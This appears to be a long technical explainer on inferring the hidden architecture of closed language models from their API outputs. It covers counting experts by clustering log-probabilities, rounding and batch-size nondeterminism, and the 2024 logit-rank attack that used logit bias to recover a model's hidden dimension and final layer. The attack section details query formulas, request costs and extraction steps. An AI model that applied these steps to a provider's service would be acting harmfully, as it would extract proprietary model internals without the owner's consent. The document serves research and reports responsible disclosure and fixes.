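For 1.250, a is 0.001 and b is 0.3745, which gives a score of 0.997. The average over all five values is also 0.997. Splitting 1.249 off as a third cluster lowers the average to 0.50, because a value alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention and the values it was grouped with are now very close to another cluster.

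The score needs at least two clusters, so it can't be used to detect a single cluster. It also works badly if the analyst doesn't merge duplicates. Nearly every GPT-4o reply has exact copies, at distance zero, so treating all 42 distinct values as separate clusters scores 0.999. AI Singapore's 12 clusters score barely higher. After merging, the 42 separate values would score 0.

A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as draws from several overlapping bell curves, one per cluster. Analysts fit it with one curve, then two, and so on, and keep the version with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

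BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of observations, L is the likelihood, which measures how well the fitted curves account for the data, and k is the number of fitted parameters, not the k in k-means. In one dimension, an extra curve adds three parameters: its mean, its width and its share of the data. With 200 observations, this raises the first term by 3 × ln 200, or about 16, so adding the curve is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than that.

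This works well for smooth data, but repeated log-probabilities aren't smooth. As a curve centred on a single value narrows, the likelihood grows without limit, so adding such a curve would always improve the BIC score. Software prevents this by setting a minimum width, but that width then largely determines the number of clusters.

Using all the tokens causes the opposite problem. With 18 differences per reply, each extra unrestricted curve adds 190 parameters, which carry a penalty of about 1,000 at n = 200. A rare cluster would be unlikely to improve the fit enough to offset that penalty.

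DBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It links values within a chosen distance of one another, keeps groups that are dense enough, and labels everything else as noise. In the example, with a minimum group size of two, a distance of 0.002 gives the two obvious clusters. A distance of 0.0005 labels five values as noise, and a distance of 0.4 gives one cluster.

The minimum size also matters. If it is five, DBSCAN discards the four GPT-4o replies at 93.99%. It also discards the 36 replies at 95.26% if the analyst has merged duplicates without weighting them, because those replies then count as one point.

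For a single measurement such as the probability of "Heads", AI Singapore's gap rule is a simple version of DBSCAN with no minimum cluster size. It makes sense to try many gaps. AI Singapore found 17 clusters with a gap of 0.0001 percentage points, 13 with 0.001 and 12 with 0.01. In its published values, the two clusters at 92.40% and 92.41% are 0.013 points apart, so they merge at a gap of 0.014, and the count then stays at 11 up to a gap of 0.30.

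The count stays at 11 over a twentyfold range of gaps, which is about as good as this kind of evidence gets. It also matches the number of different log-odds in the table. So 11 is a better answer than 12, though neither is one of the rumoured numbers of experts.

### Clusters that haven't appeared yet

A sample of replies can miss a cluster. If the cluster accounts for a share f of replies, n independent requests all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a share of 1% and 200 requests, that probability is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Getting it below 5% takes about 300 requests.

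Five of GPT-4o's 11 clusters each appeared in less than 1% of the 10,000 requests. If those shares are accurate, a run of 200 requests would find between seven and eight clusters on average. A customer who had heard that GPT-4 had eight experts might send 200 requests, count eight clusters and take this as confirmation, although sending more requests would raise the count above eight.

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and the Chao1 estimator is one of their answers. It uses the number of classes seen exactly once, f₁, and exactly twice, f₂:

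estimated total ≥ observed classes + f₁² / (2f₂)

If many classes have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. The estimate is a lower bound, because any number of extremely rare classes could exist without appearing in the sample.

Each of GPT-4o's 11 clusters has at least four replies, so the Chao1 estimate stays at 11. Of the 42 distinct values, nine occurred once and one occurred twice, so Chao1 gives 42 + 81/2, or 82.5. A common correction for small samples replaces the added term with f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), which lowers the estimate to 60. For the same 10,000 replies, the estimated minimum number of classes is therefore 11 if each cluster counts as a class, and 60 or about 80 if each distinct value does.

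Both calculations assume that each request is an independent draw from a fixed set of shares. Requests sent in quick succession may reach the same machine or share a batch with similar traffic, and 200 such requests contain less information than 200 independent draws. Spreading them over hours or days helps, but OpenAI may change the model or its traffic may shift during that time.

### From clusters to experts

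If the count is right and, as Chann hypothesizes, routing causes all the variation, the clusters would correspond to different routing paths. The number of paths depends on much more than the number of experts.

If a model has 8 experts per layer and uses two for each token, there are 28 possible pairs at each layer. Over 32 layers, a single token has 28³² possible paths, or about 2 × 10⁴⁶. The coin-flip prompt has 18 tokens, so the model makes 576 selections, and nearly all of them can affect the final logits because later tokens draw on the vectors of earlier ones.

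Hardly any of these paths occur, because the router's scores for a fixed prompt are almost the same every time. If its three highest scores are 5.1, 4.0 and 2.2, the router still picks the same two experts after a tiny disturbance. If they are 5.1, 4.000 and 3.999, the disturbance may swap the second and third experts. The paths that occur therefore differ only where two experts are nearly tied for the last slot.

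Suppose the prompt produces three such near-ties, all independent. Each can go either way, so there are up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations and up to eight clusters, whether the model has 8 experts in each layer or 64. With a different prompt, the same model might have no near-ties, which gives one cluster, or five near-ties, which give up to 32.

That suggests a simple test that requires no knowledge of the model. A model has the same number of experts for every prompt, so if the number of clusters changes with the prompt, it can't be the number of experts.

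Chann's own mechanism differs a little, because a full expert can reject a token even when that expert's score was far ahead. But the arithmetic is similar: if three of the experts that a prompt needs are sometimes full, there are again up to eight combinations. The number depends on how busy those three experts are, so it can't be used to infer how many others the model has.

Real near-ties aren't independent either. A swap in an early layer changes the vector that later layers receive, which can create or remove near-ties there. So even inferring three near-ties from eight clusters is unreliable.

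Different paths can also end up in the same cluster. *Router Drift Control* (2026) constructs an exact case in which two selections differ in only one expert, and the two differing experts have equal routing weights and produce the same output for the given input. The layer's output is then the same for both selections, and so are the final probabilities if the rest of the calculation is identical. Trained experts will seldom match exactly, but they only need to be close enough for rounding to erase the difference before the interface returns a number.

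Small numerical differences often change routes. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) compared the experts that a model's training software and serving software selected for the same text. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens had a different selection in at least one layer. Repeated requests to one service should differ less often because they use the same software. But if they differed even a tenth as often, an 18-token prompt would take far more than 11 or 12 different paths.

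*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that experts affect the size of the changes. It measured how far individual logits moved between the two kinds of software. In a dense model, the movements were small and bounded, in line with rounding error. In a mixture of experts, most were just as small, but a few were much larger, and these became more common as the two programs disagreed in more layers.

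Occasional large jumps may therefore be a better sign of a mixture of experts than the number of clusters. With a closed model, though, the jumps might also come from the provider switching between different copies or number formats. And they would only suggest that the model has experts, not how many.

### How to check the method

A blind test on models whose design is public would show whether the procedure works. One person would run the models under code names and expose only what OpenAI exposed, a single token and its top-token list. The analyst, not knowing which model was which, would choose the prompts, the clustering rule and the formula for estimating the number of experts from the clusters before seeing any data.

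The mixture-of-experts models should have very different numbers of experts. OpenAI's *gpt oss* describes a convenient pair. Both models have a hidden dimension of 2,880, but gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts in each expert layer and gpt-oss-20b has 32. If the procedure counts experts, then for every prompt it should find about four times as many in the larger model.

The trial also needs to run dense models under a realistic load. In the informal tests in *Dense is byte-reproducible*, the developer sent requests one at a time to several Qwen models, usually running each setting three times, and compared the text. The dense model gave identical replies every time, while most of the mixture-of-experts versions didn't. This difference might be an easy way to tell the two apart, but sending requests one at a time doesn't test whether it holds under a realistic load.

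This method probably wouldn't work on a busy server. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four dense open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and batched each test prompt with 1, 3, 7 or 15 exam questions. The token probabilities varied in all four models, mainly where they were between 0.1 and 0.9. The dense half of the trial could start from their set-up, though a commercial service has many more machines and much more uneven traffic.

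The informal tests don't support Chann's mechanism very well either. With only one request running, no other customer's tokens could compete for an expert, yet most of the mixture-of-experts versions still gave different outputs from run to run. One version with a third of its experts removed gave the same output in all six runs, and a 6-bit version on different software also gave the same output every time. The developer concluded that the order in which the software adds numbers matters more than how many bits each number has.

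With an open model, an experimenter can test directly whether routing causes the clusters. They record which experts each token uses, then repeat the prompt under the same load while forcing the model to use those experts again. The clusters will disappear if routing caused them and remain otherwise. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) traces small numerical differences through a mixture-of-experts model and finds changes in routing, but does not name routing as the sole cause because its experiments did not include this test.

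Even a small trial of ten models would be informative, because labeling each one as dense or mixture-of-experts by coin toss would get all ten right only about once in 1,000 attempts. Estimating the number of experts is harder. The procedure should count as failing at this if its estimate for one model varies as much between prompts as the estimates vary between models, which the near-tie argument implies will happen.

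No paper or forum post appears to report a count of a production model's experts from a procedure that has passed a test like this. AI Singapore's suggestion of 12 comes closest, but AI Singapore offered it only as a possibility. Until someone runs the trial, counting experts by clustering log-probabilities is a conjecture. The method can also be used on fewer models now, since GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't support log-probabilities.

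## March 2024: Finding the hidden dimension from the rank of the logits

In March 2024 two groups published nearly the same method for measuring the hidden dimension of a closed model, which they had developed separately. One was Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, and the other was Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California. The method does not require a theory of why the model's log-probabilities vary. Unlike counting clusters, it rests on a short proof. Both groups also tested it on models of known size, and OpenAI confirmed the sizes that Carlini's group found for five of its models.

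### Why the logits span so few directions

The last layer computes the logits as z = Wh. If the hidden dimension is d, then h has d entries and W has d columns. The layer multiplies each column of W by the matching entry of h and adds up the results, so every set of logits the model can produce is a weighted sum of the same d columns, however large the vocabulary.

The table gives W and the logits for three prompts in an invented model with d = 2 and four tokens. The prompts' hidden vectors are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1).

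| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The logits for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2. For token A that is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and the same formula works for the other three tokens. The logits for a fourth prompt would also be a weighted sum of those for the first two. An outsider can discover this from the logits and so learn that d is 2 without seeing W or h.

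In general, let the matrix Q hold the logits from n prompts, one column per prompt. Then Q = WH, where H holds the n hidden vectors. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, and W has only d columns, so

rank(Q) ≤ d

The two sides are equal if W has rank d and the hidden vectors of the prompts cover d independent directions. Equality requires at least d prompts and the logits of at least d tokens for each prompt, but not of the whole vocabulary.

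Log-probabilities differ from logits by a constant that is the same for every token but varies by prompt, and this can raise the rank by one. The three log-probability vectors of the invented model have rank 3 instead of 2. Subtracting token A's log-probability from the others removes the constant and brings the rank back to 2. Finlayson and colleagues subtract the average over all tokens, which also works.

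### Rebuilding the logits from a short list

OpenAI's chat interface returned five log-probabilities per position at the time, and the method needs thousands. Both groups filled the gap with logit bias, in the way that adding 5 to "grey" brought it into the list in the example about the sky. If the customer adds B to token i and leaves a reference token r alone, the returned log-probabilities y give

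zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

Carlini and colleagues print this equation with the sign of B reversed, but the other paper's version matches the one here, as does the "grey" example: −0.066 + 3.066 − 5 = −2.

A list of five holds the reference token and four biased ones, so each request gives four logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Carlini's group reduced the number of requests by giving one token a bias large enough that the model kept repeating it, and four others a slightly smaller bias, enough to put them in the list. Each repetition lengthens the text and produces a new hidden vector, so one request provides data that would otherwise take several prompts.

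Both groups also tried to recover five logits per request by dropping the reference token and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. Both found this numerically unstable, because after a large bias the five biased tokens hold almost all the probability, and the calculation depends on the tiny remainder, which is lost to rounding.

Carlini's group then considered a much stricter interface, which returns only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. This still reveals the probability of any other token. Let p be the probability of token t, and let N be the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the vocabulary. A bias of −1 divides exp(zₜ) by e, so the sum becomes

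N′ = N × (1 + (1/e − 1)p)

The top token's own logit doesn't change. Its log-probability is y_top = z_top − log N before the bias and y′_top = z_top − log N′ after it, so

y_top − y′_top = log(1 + (1/e − 1)p)

p = (exp(y_top − y′_top) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

Lowering the logit of token t makes the top token more likely, so y_top − y′_top is negative and so is the numerator. The denominator is also negative, about −0.632, so p is positive. This matches the derivation in the paper's appendix, although the main text mistakenly calls p a log-probability. In the sky example, a bias of −1 on "grey" raises the log-probability of "blue" from −0.4076 to −0.3490. The formula then gives −0.0569 / −0.632, or 0.090, which is the probability of "grey" in the original table.

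This method works poorly for rare tokens because they barely affect the top token's log-probability, y_top. A token with a probability of one in a million changes y_top by about 0.0000006. The formula compares two separate requests, so if the log-probabilities from identical requests differ by more than that change, the answer is meaningless.

A customer can recover logits even from an interface that returns only text, provided it accepts a bias on individual tokens. At temperature 0, the customer raises the bias on a token until the model returns that token. The bias needed equals the gap between the token's logit and the top one. A binary search, which halves the remaining range with each request, finds this gap in about ten requests. Searching for many tokens at once is faster. Carlini and colleagues compared the methods by how many bits of each logit they recovered correctly.

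| Method | What the interface returns | Requests per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top 5 log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| No reference token | Top 5 log-probabilities | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Bias of −1 | Top log-probability | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | Text only | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Best search over many tokens | Text only | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The best text-only search is close to the information limit for any such method. OpenAI allowed a bias on at most 300 tokens per request, and a reply that identifies one of 300 tokens provides at most about 8.2 bits.

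### Finding the drop

With exact arithmetic, the outsider would now compute the rank of Q and be done. Real logits contain rounding errors, which make almost every matrix look as if it had full rank. Both groups therefore used the singular value decomposition, which writes Q as

Q = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U and of V are perpendicular directions, and Σ holds a singular value for each pair of directions. The singular value measures how much the logits vary along that direction, and is zero if they don't vary along it at all. The rank is the number of singular values above zero.

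For the invented model, the singular values are 6.71, 5.48 and 0. If the interface returned 4.01 instead of 4 for token D on the third prompt, the third singular value would become 0.0024, and counting the values above zero would give 3 instead of 2. But the first value is only 1.2 times the second, while the second is about 2,300 times the third, so it is still clear that there are only two real directions.

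The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Choose more prompts than the largest plausible hidden dimension.
2. Rebuild the logits of the same set of tokens for each prompt, again using more tokens than that dimension.
3. Remove the shared constant.
4. Compute the singular values and sort them from largest to smallest.
5. Divide each value by the next one. The position of the largest ratio is the estimate of d.

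Too few prompts won't reveal the hidden dimension. When Carlini's group tested Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, they saw no drop in the singular values until they had sent more than 2,048 prompts. After that, extra prompts added only tiny singular values. Finlayson's group suggests collecting about 1,000 more outputs than the hidden dimension.

### What noise does to the small singular values

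Rounding puts a floor under the singular values. If every entry of an n by m matrix contains an independent error with standard deviation s, the errors alone produce singular values of up to about

s(√n + √m)

For 6,000 prompts, 6,000 tokens and errors of 0.01, the noise floor is about 1.5. Rounding logits to the nearest 0.125, a step size that appeared in GPT-4o's log-probabilities, produces errors of about 0.036 and raises the floor to about 5.6. Any real direction with a singular value below the floor is indistinguishable from noise, so the estimate of the hidden dimension d is too low.

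GPT-2 Small has a hidden dimension of 768, but Carlini and colleagues recovered 757. When they examined the hidden vectors directly, they also found only 757 directions in use at the model's default precision. At 64-bit precision they found all 768, but about a dozen were far weaker than the rest. The procedure had therefore measured the number of directions the model effectively uses, which isn't always the same as its specified hidden dimension.

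Compressing the weights does much less harm. Carlini's group ran LLaMA 7B with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights and got the same dimension each time. Rounding W changes the logits slightly, but W still has only d columns, so the logits still span at most d directions. Errors raise the rank only if they enter after the model has multiplied W by h.

Nondeterminism can do that, because the outsider assembles each set of logits from many requests. Suppose two servers run the invented model, and rounding gives them slightly different hidden vectors for the same prompt, (2, 1) and (2.1, 1). Each server's logits satisfy the rule that C equals A plus B. But if the outsider gets A and B from the first server and C from the second, the logits are 2, 1 and 3.1, which break the rule. No hidden vector could produce them, so the assembled set adds a direction that the model doesn't have.

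This is why Finlayson and colleagues had to identify which copy of the model had replied. To do this, the outsider keeps the top two unbiased tokens in the list, which leaves room for only three biased ones. If each request goes to one of four copies at random, the outsider also has to keep querying until one copy has covered the whole vocabulary. A full set of 100,000 logits then takes about 133,000 requests, compared with 25,000 when the interface always gives the same answer.

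Small errors across all the logits raise the singular values after the drop but don't move the drop, so the estimate stays the same. Each prompt whose logits are badly wrong adds a large singular value and moves the drop one place to the right, so 500 such prompts could raise the estimate by 500.

### What the two groups recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tested the procedure on six open models.

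| Model | True hidden dimension | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Every estimate except the one for GPT-2 Small is within one of the true value. In a post about the work, the researchers attribute the missing direction in Pythia-1.4B to normalization, a step that rescales h just before the last layer. One common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries of h, which removes a direction. It then adds a learned constant, which usually restores that direction. Another version, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the average.

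Subtracting the average logits over all prompts cancels the learned constant, so the rank falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm and stays the same if it uses RMSNorm. This test gave the right answer for the open models they tried, and it indicated LayerNorm for OpenAI's ada and babbage, as expected for relatives of GPT-2. The type of normalization is a minor detail of the architecture, but an outsider can learn it without extra queries.

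OpenAI then gave the group permission to try the method on five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

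OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were exactly right. It asked the group not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo, and the group didn't extract that model's last layer.

The same decomposition gives the whole last layer, or projection matrix, W. Once the outsider has the logits of every token, UΣ equals W multiplied by an unknown d by d matrix G. More queries can't reveal W exactly. In the invented model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first entry of every hidden vector leaves every logit unchanged, so no output could distinguish the two versions. When the group checked their matrices against the real ones, they chose the G that fitted best. The typical error per weight was then 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

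Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in how customers could use the d-dimensional space that a model's logits occupy, which works as a signature. They found that an output from one saved version of Pythia-70M fitted that version's space, but not the spaces of the versions saved just before and after it. If the logits change but stay in the same space, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space also changes, the provider has altered the last layer.

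Knowing the space also reduces the number of logits needed for each later prompt. In the invented model, anyone who knows that C is A plus B and D is A minus B needs only two logits per prompt. For a real model, d logits are enough to calculate the logits for the rest of the vocabulary.

### 4,096 or 4,608?

Finlayson's group didn't work with OpenAI, so they were free to publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from version 0125 and put the cost at under $1,000. By their figures, recovering probabilities for the full vocabulary on 4,096 prompts would have cost about $2,700, but finding the dimension requires probabilities for only a few thousand tokens per prompt. At the same price per request, 6,000 prompts with 6,000 tokens each would cost about $240.

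The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true dimension was 4,096. They argued that developers traditionally choose powers of two and that corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate. With 504 corrupted outputs, a model with a dimension of 4,096 would appear to have one of 4,600.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, thought they had overlooked 4,608, and gave it about even odds. It lies inside the measured range and equals 2⁹ × 3², which suits the hardware. Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used to run language models, has 108 processing units. Software splits a large matrix multiplication into tiles and shares them among these units. Because 108 is divisible by 9, the work can be shared more evenly if the dimension is too. With tiles 128 wide, for example, a dimension of 4,608 makes 36 tiles across, and three rows of them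 occupy all 108 units. A dimension of 4,096 makes 32 tiles across, so three rows leave 12 units idle.

Erdil's number seems the better guess. For the dimension to be 4,096, between 504 and 554 outputs, or about one in eleven, would have to be bad, and each would have to add its own direction. That could happen if the researchers sometimes combined logits from different copies of the model, but they report no evidence of it. OpenAI also doesn't always use powers of two. Babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536 and GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and a participant in the forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* gives 12,288 for davinci, the largest GPT-3 model.

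The hardware argument is only suggestive, though, since many dimensions are divisible by 9 and many successful models have a dimension that isn't. The main appeal of 4,608 is that the measurement doesn't need correcting. Carlini's group knows the exact dimension of an earlier version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, but the two versions may differ.

### Why experts leave no trace in the rank

Mixture-of-experts layers come before the final multiplication by W, and each one outputs a vector with d entries per token, whichever experts the router picks. The choice of experts changes the values in h but not how many there are, so Q = WH has the same maximum rank whether the model has 8 experts per layer, 128 or none. A perfect measurement of the rank would give the same result for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, although the larger model has four times as many experts per layer.

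This is also why the method avoids the trouble with counting clusters. If a near-tie in the router sends a token to a different expert, the log-probabilities may jump to another cluster, but the new logits still lie in the same d-dimensional space. The jumps don't change the dimension, as long as the outsider doesn't mix logits from different clusters when assembling a prompt's logits.

The rank doesn't reveal the number of layers either, so estimating the parameter count requires an assumption about the model's shape. Erdil used the rule of thumb that a dense model has roughly 10 × layers × d² parameters. With d = 4,096, each layer adds about 168 million, so the rule gives 5.4 billion for the 32 layers of Meta's Llama 2 7B, somewhat below its actual size. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that the open models they knew with a dimension of 4,096 usually had about 7 billion parameters, and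 suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had a similar number of active ones. Erdil thought the total could be three or four times as high if the model was a mixture of experts. These parameter counts depend on guesses about what OpenAI would sensibly have built, because the logits support only the dimension.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues say they had known of the method since 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the interfaces of production models. They built a proof of concept in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted customers' ability to combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

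OpenAI's API still applied the logit bias when picking tokens, but it now returned the log-probabilities from before the bias. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a customer who had been giving chosen tokens a bias of 100, so that the top-token list would show only those, asked for a way around the change. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for the change, though the company seems to have emailed some customers.

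OpenAI lengthened the top-token list from 5 to 20 at about the same time. The new limit appears in *chore(api): update docs*, a change to the company's Python library released in version 1.13.4 on 13 March. This gave customers more data without reopening the leak. Each new prompt adds d unknowns, the entries of its hidden vector, but the interface returns only 20 values. For a model with a dimension in the thousands, the unknowns always outnumber the values returned, however many prompts an outsider sends.

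The text-only search still worked, because the bias still affected the reply. Carlini and colleagues estimated that separating the two settings made the attack about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on that cost to protect its models, but pointed out that anyone who had already mapped a model's d-dimensional space could publish it, which would make later extractions affordable even from text. Both groups expected that removing logit bias altogether would stop their methods, though customers who use it to block or steer words would lose it. But Carlini's group warned that other settings, such as temperature, might leak the same information, and in 2026 Ellis and colleagues described a way to estimate the dimension without logit bias.

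A provider could also falsify the result. Carlini's group added extra columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random noise, which made the model appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768. The noise was strong enough to look like real directions but too weak to affect the model's predictions noticeably. A measured rank is therefore good evidence of the hidden dimension only if the provider hasn't disguised it, which outsiders would find hard to check.

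The groups disagreed about whether providers needed to do anything. Finlayson's group opposed new restrictions. Carlini's group treated the leak as a vulnerability but thought it was better to make it public. They argued that it existed whether or not they reported it, and that malicious users would probably have found it too, since Finlayson's group had. They don't expect the leak to expose the rest of a model, because the calculations before the last layer aren't linear. They had agreed to delete everything they collected from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo models, and did so before they thought of the LayerNorm test, so they never found out which kind of normalization those models use.

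## 2025: Rounding and batch size as a rival explanation of the clusters

A model without experts can also return several distinct log-probabilities for the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives the best-known explanation. Like the 2021 reply on OpenAI's forum, it starts from rounding. It then explains that rounding can differ between identical requests because the server groups its additions differently depending on how many requests it is handling.

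### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. They round each sum to fit, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer works in decimal with three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4 from left to right. It gets 1,234, rounds that to 1,230, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

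Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. The numbers were four values and their negatives, so the true total was zero. Rounding errors can occur in far more places in a language model, since every entry in a matrix product is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms.

### How a tiny error becomes a visible step

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a fraction that holds its digits. If the fraction has m bits, the numbers between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are 2ᵉ⁻ᵐ apart. The spacing therefore doubles each time the numbers pass a power of two.

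| Format | Fraction bits | Spacing from 8 to 16 | Spacing from 16 to 32 | Spacing from 32 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000038 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.0156 | 0.0313 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (a common version) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

BF16 is popular for running language models because it takes up half the memory of FP32 and covers almost the same range. However, its numbers are coarsely spaced. The next BF16 number after 20 is 20.125, so the software rounds any value between them to the nearer one.

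Suppose a dense model has just two plausible next tokens, with logits of 20.0624 and exactly 18.5 before the final rounding. The first logit rounds to 20, so the difference is 1.5 and the first token has a probability of 81.8%. On the next request, a different order of addition somewhere in the network makes the first logit 20.0626, which rounds to 20.125. The difference is now 1.625 and the probability is 83.5%. Rounding has turned a change of 0.0002 in the logit into a change of 0.125, and no value in between can occur. Clustering the replies would therefore produce two clusters, even though the model has no experts.

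The coarse spacing also makes exact ties common. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, ran 19 open models in BF16 on several kinds of text. The two highest logits were identical at 1.16% of positions in the median case and 6.21% in the worst. When they are tied, moving either logit by one step decides which token the model picks at temperature 0.

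### Why a busy server adds differently

Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU to test whether GPUs add numbers in whatever order their processing cores finish, as many people assumed. Every result was identical to the last bit. Some GPU operations do depend on which core finishes first, but running a language model typically requires none of them. If a server received exactly the same set of requests twice, it would give exactly the same answers.

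But a customer's request arrives with different requests each time, which changes the batch size. The kernel, the program that carries out one operation on the chip, usually adapts to the batch size. A large batch has enough separate sums to occupy every core, so each core works out whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and add up the partial totals. This groups the same numbers differently, so the rounding can differ.

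A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on how many others the chip is processing. Most matrix-multiplication kernels aren't. The same problem affects servers that use CPUs or Google's TPUs.

Load is only one source of variation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) adds the type of GPU, the number of GPUs that share a model and the size of the blocks into which a kernel divides its work. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the software that computes attention (the step in which a token draws on earlier ones), and the text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts. A provider that runs one model on several kinds of machine could therefore produce clusters even if its load never changed.

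### The Feynman test

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba. The model produced 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

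The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 replies were identical. An ordinary kernel might split attention over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, or into a different number of pieces under a different load. The batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256, so the last piece has the remaining 232 tokens.

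This slows the server down, because the kernel can't use the fastest method for each batch. The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, by requesting 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved one took 42. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a similar slowdown for SGLang, another serving program, whose deterministic mode reduced the throughput of Llama-3 models by up to 52%. So providers have a strong financial reason to leave the variation in place.

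The model in the Feynman test is a mixture of experts with 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active per token, as its name indicates. The post never discusses experts or routing, but using this kind of model makes the result more relevant to Chann's claim about GPT-4.

Chann had argued that other customers' tokens fill up the experts and displace some of the user's own. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition, but they don't reserve room in an expert for the user's tokens. If full experts had been dropping tokens during the test, some of the 1,000 replies should still have differed with these kernels, but they were all identical. So a mixture of experts can give 80 different answers to one question at temperature 0 without overflow, and varied answers from GPT-4 aren't evidence that its experts were full.

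Chann could still be right about GPT-4. OpenAI may have set a limit on each expert, and the Feynman test can't rule that out. The test also doesn't show that experts are irrelevant to the variation in Qwen3, because fixing the order of addition also prevents rounding from changing the router's choices. The 80 replies may have come from small errors in the final logits, from changes of expert, or from both. Sending the same 1,000 requests to a dense model would have helped separate these causes, but the company used the dense Qwen-3-8B only for the speed test.

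### Clusters in dense models

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, did measure dense models. They ran each text alone twice, the second time as a check, and then in a batch with others. The two solo runs always chose the same tokens. The table shows how far the gap between the two highest logits moved when the batch size went from 1 to 32. It covers Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, at 32,640 positions.

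| Format | Smallest change above zero | Standard deviation | 99.9% of changes were within | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| FP16 | 0.0078 | 0.0105 | 0.047 | 45 |
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 0.0837 | 0.375 | 320 |

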